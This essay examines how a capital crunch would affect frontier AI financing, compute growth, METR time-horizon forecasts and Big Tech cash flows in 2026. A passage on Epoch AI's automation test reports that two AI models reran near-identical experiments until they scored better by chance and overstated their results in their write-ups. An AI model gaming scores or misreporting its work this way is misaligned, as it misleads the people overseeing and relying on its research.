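# Would a Capital Crunch Slow Frontier AI or Move It onto State and Big Tech Balance Sheets?

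## Who pays for frontier AI and what a capital crunch would cut off

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the research and training that produce them. A few companies and company divisions, called frontier labs, do most of this work; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main expense is compute, the computing capacity they use to train, test and run models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers are betting that computing power will remain important and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-center investment.

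Customers cover only part of that bill. Investors, lenders, a few very large technology companies and, to a smaller degree, states pay the rest. In a capital crunch, investors and lenders supply much less money to AI, or supply it only at a much higher price. The effect on the most advanced work depends on which funders pay for which parts of it.

### Where a dollar goes

When an investor buys newly issued OpenAI shares, much of the money goes to a hyperscaler, a company that owns and rents out computing on a very large scale, because OpenAI rents most of its computing. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Microsoft alone made $24.1 billion in sales to OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*. Microsoft in turn buys chips, many of them from Nvidia. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*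 (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the revenue of Nvidia's data-center business at $75.2 billion in a single quarter in early 2026. Nvidia then pays TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced chips.

Labs rent computing capacity partly because they cannot easily borrow. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that neither could support large infrastructure loans alone. Signing with a hyperscaler in effect lets them use its creditworthiness as well as its machines.

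Money invested in AI companies can also return to the investors as revenue. Amazon and Alphabet own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). Microsoft paid for part of its roughly $13 billion stake in OpenAI with credits that OpenAI spends on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies that use the money to buy Nvidia chips. *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026), a venture investor's map of the industry, calls this circular financing neither fraudulent nor unusual, so long as nobody presents it as outside demand.

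Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends all of it on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $7 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips. The lab has raised $10 billion, the cloud company has $10 billion of revenue and the chipmaker has $7 billion of sales, but no outside customer or investor has contributed any money. The computing and the models trained on it are real, but if the chipmaker stops investing, the lab's funding, the cloud company's revenue and the chipmaker's own sales all fall at once.

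### The terms, with an example

A hypothetical hyperscaler, Northcloud, has $100 billion left from one year's customer payments after it pays wages, electricity and taxes. This is its operating cash flow. In the same year it spends $120 billion on chips, buildings and power equipment, which is its capital expenditure, or capex. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, is -$20 billion. Northcloud has to cover the $20 billion shortfall from its savings or by selling bonds or shares.

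A company with negative free cash flow can still be far from bankruptcy. In mid-2026, analysts expected Amazon's free cash flow for the year to be more than $12 billion negative, but they also expected it to end the year with over $100 billion in cash and similar assets, according to Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer*.

Now Northcloud wants another $30 billion data center but would rather not add to its capex or debt. It helps set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company created to borrow for this one project. Investors put $3 billion into the SPV, lenders put in $27 billion, and Northcloud signs a lease promising to pay rent for many years once the building opens. Lenders accept the deal because Northcloud can be relied on to pay the rent. Until the lease begins, Northcloud's promise is an off-balance-sheet commitment, which is binding but not recorded as debt.

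Meta's Hyperion data center works much like this. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Meta committed to five successive four-year leases starting in 2029 and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the building goes up for sale, and Meta covers any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. The arrangement costs at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, or over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta accepts the extra cost because the arrangement keeps its balance sheet smaller and supports its share price.

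Such promises are now larger than ordinary borrowing. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of them at seven large technology companies. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that total with recorded debt, which Fed governor Michael Barr expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the larger one adds up payments due over decades at face value.

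### The layers of money

Two figures give a rough estimate of how much Big Tech pays from its own funds, which no single source reports. Newton puts the hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 at about $775 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the five companies' bond issuance this year at $228 billion to $296 billion. Even if all of that money went into capex, roughly $500 billion would have to come mostly from operating cash flow and savings.

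| Layer | Latest approximate size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer revenue | $116–140 billion a year | Newton |
| Big Tech's own cash | Around $500 billion in 2026 | Derived from Newton and EconoTimes |
| Private investment in US AI companies | $286 billion in 2025 | Wang and Chen |
| Bonds and similar debt | Over $680 billion issued by October 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Private credit and private equity for data centers | About $245 billion in 2025 | Newton |
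| Supplier finance | Chipmaker guarantees of up to about $138 billion | Cape Fear Advisors |
| State money | No separate count | |

These rows overlap and should not be added together. A hyperscaler's bond counts as debt in one row, but it also helps fund capex that the company partly covers with its own cash. A loan to an SPV can appear under both debt and private credit. The customer figure is probably too low by now because it uses lab revenues from February and May 2026. Annualized revenue was then $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. Most rows also cover the whole AI industry, not just frontier development.

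State money is the hardest to see, and Newton's map has no layer for it. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that buys into a lab looks like any other shareholder, and a sales tax exemption on data-center equipment appears as a lower bill for the builder.

Chipmakers also provide supplier finance, both by investing in their customers and by backing their customers' debts. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's findings, describes chipmakers guaranteeing the resale value of chips that borrowers have pledged to lenders. The largest single guarantee is Nvidia's, of up to $105 billion for a data-center campus in Ohio, which Cape Fear Advisors trace to an August 2026 filing. Nvidia would pay only if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay.

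### What closes first

Loans for unfinished projects look the most exposed, because a half-built data center earns no rent and its lenders depend on everything going to plan. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) reports that credit investors already prefer completed projects to ones under construction and are asking for faster repayment and stronger lease protections. Brill manages bond portfolios that may hold this debt, so this account comes from the lending side. Smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, and independent developers would feel tighter lending first. Some were having trouble even during the boom. When Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to lend its customers $500 billion, it said those customers had been struggling to finance chips and data centers. The plan rests on memorandums of understanding, so the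 $500 billion is a target and cannot yet be counted as money available in a crisis.

New share sales by the labs are the next weak point. A lab that spends more than it earns needs someone to buy its shares every year or so, and without a credit rating it has few other ways to raise money. Supplier finance might fill some of the gap, since a chipmaker has good reason to keep its customers in business. But the chipmaker's own income comes from those customers, so it would have less money to offer when they need it.

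Strong hyperscalers would probably keep selling bonds but pay more interest on them. In late November 2026, investment-grade companies as a group were paying less than 0.8 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, so that premium could rise before borrowing became impossible. Oracle is in a weaker position, and Brill notes that investors have already demanded more interest from it than before. Operating cash flow is the least exposed private source of funding because it comes from advertisers, shoppers and office-software customers, who are not investing in AI.

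A capital crunch would reduce the labs' customer revenue. Newton estimates that companies building products on top of AI models pay the labs about $25 billion a year in usage fees. Many of those companies are start-ups funded by venture capital, so part of the labs' revenue comes indirectly from investors. State funding depends on politics and could rise or fall.

### Share prices, funding and spending

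People use "AI crash" to mean a fall in share prices, new funding, or spending on compute. Only a fall in compute spending directly reduces the computing available to researchers.

A company neither gains nor loses money when one investor sells its existing shares to another, even at half last month's price. If Northcloud's shares halve, its customers still pay it the same $100 billion, and it can keep buying chips. Something similar happened in mid-2026. Axios described chip shares as being in a "malaise" at a time when hyperscalers were still paying for most of the build-out and planned to spend about $775 billion that year.

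A lower share price makes new funding more expensive. A lab worth $100 billion that raises $10 billion gives up about 9 percent of its equity. At half the valuation, it would give up about 17 percent for the same $10 billion, and existing owners may prefer to raise less. A lab without profits would then soon have to cut computing. Northcloud would be less affected. Without outside money, and without drawing on its savings, it would have to reduce capex from $120 billion to $100 billion, a drop of one-sixth.

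Managers may also cut spending before they have to. Brill observes that investors used to read a big spending announcement as a sign of ambition and now look harder at what it does to cash flow and debt, so a falling share price can push a company with plenty of money to spend less. Axios notes that if all the hyperscalers did this together, chipmakers' revenue would also fall and the trouble could spread through the economy. But someone at each company has to decide to cut, and a company with its own cash and a determined owner can keep spending.

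### The build-out and the training run

The trillions of dollars in headlines are for the whole build-out of data centers, power connections and chips, which serves everyone who uses AI. Training the next frontier model takes only a fraction of that. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for power connections and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. US developers have announced plans for as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032. That equals a thousand such campuses, which would cost about $8.2 trillion.

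A training run costs less than the campus it uses, because the campus remains usable afterwards. Suppose the equipment lasts five years, the buildings and power connections last twenty, and a run occupies the entire site for three months. The run's share of the construction cost would be about $310 million, and electricity would add tens of millions. On a campus ten times as large, the share would be about $3 billion, or 0.4 percent of the hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026.

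This understates what a frontier model costs to develop. It leaves out salaries, interest, data and the experiments that come before the final run, and somebody has to pay for the campus before anyone can train on it. Still, the gap is wide enough that investors could abandon most of the planned build-out and leave more than enough machines to train a frontier model, held by companies that can afford to run them. A crunch would cut off the growth in computing, and perhaps the capacity to serve many more users, well before it cut off training.

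### Stop, slow or change owner

A capital crunch could stop frontier development, slow it or change who owns it. Development would stop if nobody with the machines and staff were willing to pay for another frontier model. It would slow if the same organizations carried on with less computing than planned, so each advance arrived later. It would change owners if a lab ran short of money and a hyperscaler or a government took over its people, models and computing contracts.

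A capital crunch can easily slow frontier AI and change who owns it at the same time. For anyone who wants the riskiest work to be stoppable, the slowdown helps by giving them more time, but the change of owner works against them, because a lab that has moved from venture capital to advertising profits or a state budget no longer needs to persuade outside investors to keep it going.

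## How much a fall in computing spending would slow AI progress

A capital crunch would slow AI only to the extent that progress depends on compute. The most direct attempt to measure that dependence uses the time horizon, a gauge of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete about half the software tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

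Between 2019 and 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute behind frontier models also grew fairly steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model linking the two trends to estimate how long a compute slowdown would delay later milestones.

### From compute to ability

The model has two equations. One describes the ability of a trained AI model:

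Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50 percent time horizon in minutes. C is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. A is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies C, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The product A × C is called effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, and at this stage it only has to be smooth.

The other equation describes how algorithms improve over time t, in years:

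dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both are positive. The equation's form comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

This equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than people, limits how fast algorithms improve. They point out that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

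Write g(Y) for the yearly proportional growth rate of Y, and likewise for the other quantities. If 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

To find g(A), divide the second equation by A, which makes g(A) proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, g(A) settles at a constant rate. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

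g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Now suppose that labs split their research computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as the total, R, and the two results combine into

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

The growth rate of the time horizon is a multiple of the growth rate of compute. Whether the multiple is fixed depends on γ, which could in principle change as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because the horizon and compute both grew steadily. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

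They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiple about 0.89. At that multiple, a horizon that doubles every seven months corresponds to compute that grows roughly 3.8-fold a year.

### The test and the 2025 forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family come in several sizes but share training methods, so A is nearly fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

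The analysis used 30 data points, most of them time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. The Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does it. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope accounted for about 91 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little for the biggest. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

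The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also covers only the link between compute and ability. The data do not measure how fast experiments improve algorithms, which is the part of the model that leaves out researchers.

The forecast reconstructs OpenAI's research computing from 2018 to 2025, then follows the company's spending plan to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. Under that plan, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50 percent reliability, and seven years later than the simple trend implies at 80 percent. The delay is longer at 80 percent because more of the progress needed to get there falls in the years of slower compute growth.

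These delays come from slower growth alone, without a crash. They would be longer if the bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data reflects a real decline in γ. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such a decline, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

### What has happened since

The forecast dates from November 2025, and its timeline is already outdated. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised results, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

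By March the tasks were running out again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that the exponential trend continues for some abilities. It gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. How fast time horizons are growing is better established than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's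 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach it. At one doubling every four months, a model would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. Even the low end of Cotra's interval gives late 2027, well before the simple trend's date of 2029 and the later date of 2033.

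Faster compute growth does not obviously explain the change. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. If research computing grew at that rate, the model would predict that the horizon doubles every ten months rather than every four. The comparison is rough because a lab's research computing can grow faster than the industry's total capacity, but research computing would have to grow more than tenfold a year to match a four-month doubling.

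A change of method partly explains this. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The trend sped up when labs began using more compute to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, so the size of the change is uncertain. The second equation includes only smooth improvement, so it cannot produce a jump of this kind. The model may still be a fair guide to how less compute would affect progress between such jumps, but its starting pace is now out of date.

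### Halved growth and frozen budgets

At the model's original pace, compute grows 3.8-fold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute still grows about 1.95-fold a year, and the horizon doubles every fourteen months. Going from 12 hours to a working month then takes 53 months instead of 27. If the horizon starts from its recent pace of doubling every four months, the same halving gives an eight-month doubling time, and the same increase takes 30 months instead of 15. A crunch that halved the growth rate of compute could therefore leave AI advancing only slightly more slowly than its average pace from 2019 to 2025.

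A frozen budget is harsher, but compute still grows because chips improve. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, a lab with constant spending has 40 percent more compute each year. In the model, this is a quarter of the old growth rate, and the seven-month doubling time becomes 28 months. Spending would have to fall by about 29 percent a year for compute to stop growing.

Progress would continue at that point too. The proportional result holds only once growth has settled down, which takes time. With E fixed, researchers still run the same number of experiments each year and find improvements, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find. If β equals 1, an illustrative value, the growth rate of A halves in a little under ten months and then keeps falling. Whitfill and colleagues also say the adjustment takes months, at least while inputs grow quickly.

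A lab can also protect its next model, but doing so slows progress on later ones. One calculation by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that training uses a tenth of research computing and experiments use the rest. If a lab moved 10 percent of the total from experiments to training, it would double its training compute and, in their model, lengthen the time horizon by about 37 percent. It would also run 11 percent fewer experiments, so later improvement would be slower. The next release after a crunch might therefore look healthy even if the lab's research had already begun to slow.

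### Cheaper ability

Better algorithms and cheaper chips both reduce the cost of training an AI model of a given ability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their model that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, although their confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Combined with a 40 percent yearly gain in computing per dollar, this would cut the training cost almost fivefold a year.

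At that rate, a lab that loses half its training budget while the rest of the field carries on falls only about five months behind, if it can learn of the field's improvements. The same proportional cut across all labs would slow frontier AI much more, because every lab would run fewer experiments and there would be fewer improvements to learn from.

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling even faster, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Even in a crunch, users content with last year's performance could pay far less for it. The frontier would advance more slowly, but capabilities that labs had already reached, including dangerous ones, would keep spreading to people with smaller budgets.

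### Chips already on the way

The frozen-budget example treats computing as if a lab buys it and uses it up within the year, which fits a lab that rents. But the industry as a whole owns chips that last several years, and new orders only add to that stock, often a year or more after the buyer places them.

Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing at the end of 2026, and additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60 of the 100 units arrived in 2026. Buyers have already ordered 150 more for delivery in 2027. A crunch at the start of 2027 cuts new orders to 75 units a year, half the previous level, and they stay there. Each order takes a year to arrive, and for simplicity no chips wear out.

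| End of year | Installed computing if the boom continues | Installed computing after the crunch |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 250 | 250 |
| 2028 | 625 | 325 |
| 2029 | 1,563 | 400 |

The crunch does not affect installed computing in 2027. It grows 2.5-fold that year as planned, and would have done so even if orders had dropped to zero. In 2028 it grows by only 30 percent, leaving the industry at the end of the year with about half the computing it would have had without the crunch. By the end of 2029 it has about a quarter.

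The delay could be shorter if buyers cancel orders, which they may be able to do depending on their contracts and on how far construction has gone, or if labs can no longer pay to rent the chips that arrive. But training a model takes months after the chips arrive, so the effect on released models would come later still. A crunch could also free some machines for research, because start-ups short of money would buy less AI.

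In a discussion with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a reader of an essay on a possible AI crash suggested that a burst bubble might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which both depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field. The iPhone didn't depend on growing investment in the same way, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

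Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but thought that share prices could crash without such a fall, since the hyperscalers' revenues do not swing much with the economy. Todd added that this argument had seemed more plausible when the essay first appeared, before so much of the spending came from debt and capex took up so much of the companies' revenue. Todd also said that past investment has "baked in" a good deal of compute growth, so a cut made now might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have drawn investors back.

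After hearing this, the reader thought it less likely that falling investment and disappointing models would reinforce each other. The table supports that conclusion for a short crunch, because models would keep improving through the first year of bad financial news and give investors a reason to return. In a crunch that lasts three years or more, the slowdown would still come, only later, so the reader's original worry still applies.

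### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that compute, rather than research labor, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tested the case where human researchers matter. If labor gets about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The cut returns to 50 percent if a crunch slows hiring as much as it slows computing. Human labor barely changes the result because it grows slowly, but AI labor can grow much faster.

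The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

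The doubling is a rough estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the pace in its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it free access to their models.

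To double the pace of overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one part of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten times because ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report their own speed-up as about twelve times.

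*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when researchers can produce ideas faster, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli treats progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the machines used for research and development. If both inputs grow at the same rate, labor accounts for 55 percent of their joint effect. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this split attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and 36 percent to research computing. The split is deduced from what a sensible lab would do, since Anthropic has not published how it divides its compute. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the lab would have added fewer of them, and AI assistance would account for more of the acceleration. But on Tadepalli's account, a lab that could no longer buy chips would lose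 a good part of the speed-up.

Epoch AI's test of fully automated research produced a much less impressive result than METR's study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Their results were compared with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique invented by humans that neither model had seen, which trains an AI model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

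Newer models did better, but they had probably learned the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 attempted the same but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company where skilled people choose the projects, use AI to do them faster and discard what fails, while Epoch AI tested AI without those people. METR's November update found a similar weakness in AI's judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI now makes good researchers more productive but does not yet replace them, so a lab in a crunch would need to keep its researchers as well as its chips.

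AI labor also runs on chips. If a lab needs twice as much compute to run twice as many AI researchers, then labor and experiments rise and fall together, and growth in the time horizon is again proportional to growth in compute. AI labor could grow faster than compute if each unit of it kept getting cheaper. In the most favorable case, AI does all the research work, and the amount of AI labor a fixed budget buys grows 13-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices. With the same labor weight as before, the time horizon would then double about every nine months on a frozen budget, instead of every 28. Epoch AI's test suggests that labs are still well short of that case, and prices would probably fall more slowly if labs ran fewer experiments.

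Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In the table, a crunch that began in January 2027 would not reduce installed computing until 2028. If the extrapolation were right, the chips needed to reach superintelligence would already be installed or on order even if investors withdrew tomorrow.

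## Alphabet, Meta and their peers building on their own cash

Hyperscalers get most of their money from customers, so they look better placed than anyone to keep building through a capital crunch. Two of them also develop frontier AI themselves. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle contribute to frontier AI mainly by renting computing power to other labs.

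But in 2026 even these companies began spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and they covered the difference with new shares, bonds and money they would once have returned to shareholders. Big Tech therefore cannot fund its current plans without outside money, and whether it could fund frontier AI on a smaller budget depends on how much spending would have to fall.

### Cash in and cash out

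The table compares what each company earned with what it spent, in billions of dollars. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), the Meta figures from *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the Amazon figures from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Microsoft and Oracle figures are older and come from a Reuters analysis, *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026). The last column gives the cut in capex that would have brought free cash flow to zero.

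| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | -9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | -2.1 | 6% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | -42.4 | 20% |
| Microsoft | October–December 2025 | 35.8 | 37.5 | -1.7 | 5% |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | -23.7 | 43% |

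Microsoft's row makes its position look slightly worse than it was, because the capex figure includes leased equipment that Microsoft pays for over several years. Its more recent figures make its position look better than it is. *AI“资本局* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of Morgan Stanley research, reports that Microsoft now assumes its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. The change moved many leases into a category that Microsoft leaves out of capex, so its reported spending fell although it owed the same rent.

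Savings could cover these gaps for a while. Meta held $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September and owed $80.92 billion in long-term debt (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). Those holdings would cover shortfalls the size of last quarter's for almost ten years. Analysts expected Amazon to hold at least $100 billion at the end of 2026, which would cover its shortfall for a little over two years.

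The gaps will grow if the companies follow their plans. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon is keeping to its plan to spend about $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025. Alphabet has promised a significant increase for 2027, and analysts expect it to spend about $300 billion. Amazon's management also forecast a significant increase for 2027 on its October earnings call, and chief executive Andy Jassy said the company could fund it. Meta has given no figure for 2027.

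### How Alphabet and Meta ran short

Alphabet reported free cash flow of -$5.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, its first negative figure since Google went public in 2004, according to TechSpot's *Google records its first negative free cash flow since going public* (2026). The third quarter was worse because capex had risen from $24.0 billion to $51.4 billion in a year.

Timing made Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow look worse than the underlying trend. Changes in items such as inventory, unpaid bills and taxes used $17.4 billion of cash, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow rose 13 percent to $127.1 billion, only $4.8 billion short of the company's $132.0 billion in capex. Rijo calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If operating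 cash flow stays at $42 billion, capex will exceed it by $21 billion to $31 billion that quarter.

Alphabet prepared for this well in advance. It cut share buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to zero, and in June it announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, which together raised more than four times the quarter's shortfall.

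Meta ran short of cash later, but had expected to. It bought back $26.3 billion of its shares in 2025 and then stopped. In May 2026 its managers showed the board three scenarios, all requiring Meta to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, possibly starting that autumn. Meta then had its first negative quarter in more than a decade, from July to September.

A special committee of Meta's board wanted the company to raise money before others did. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's worry that "competitors saturate various funding options", with Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. The committee thought Meta had enough money for its current needs but doubted that investors' money would still be available later.

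On October 26, Meta offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones. Strong demand let Meta raise the ordinary share offering to $25 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). Most of this money has yet to reach Meta. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) explains that two banks arranged the sale of the ordinary shares in advance, and Meta will receive about $24.9 billion when it settles with them, possibly as late as November 2027. Almazora adds that Meta may sell up to $60 billion of non-voting shares from 2027, and that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, Meta's chip suppliers, were interested in up to $5 billion of the October shares.

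Shareholders disliked the spending. Meta's shares rose more than 5 percent in the hours after its results on October 21, then ended the next day down 7 percent. Alphabet's fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading a week later, a loss of more than $280 billion, according to Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Amazon's fell 7 percent after hours the next day, even though its cloud business had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years. Luke Lango, an analyst Gerut quotes, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying with shareholders' money instead of its own cash, and saw no lack of demand for AI.

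None of the three companies lowered its plans. Meta raised the bottom of its forecast by $5 billion, and less than a week after the 7 percent fall, investors bought more shares than it had first offered. New shares became more expensive for these companies to sell in October, but investors were still buying, so the month was only a mild test of what a crunch would do.

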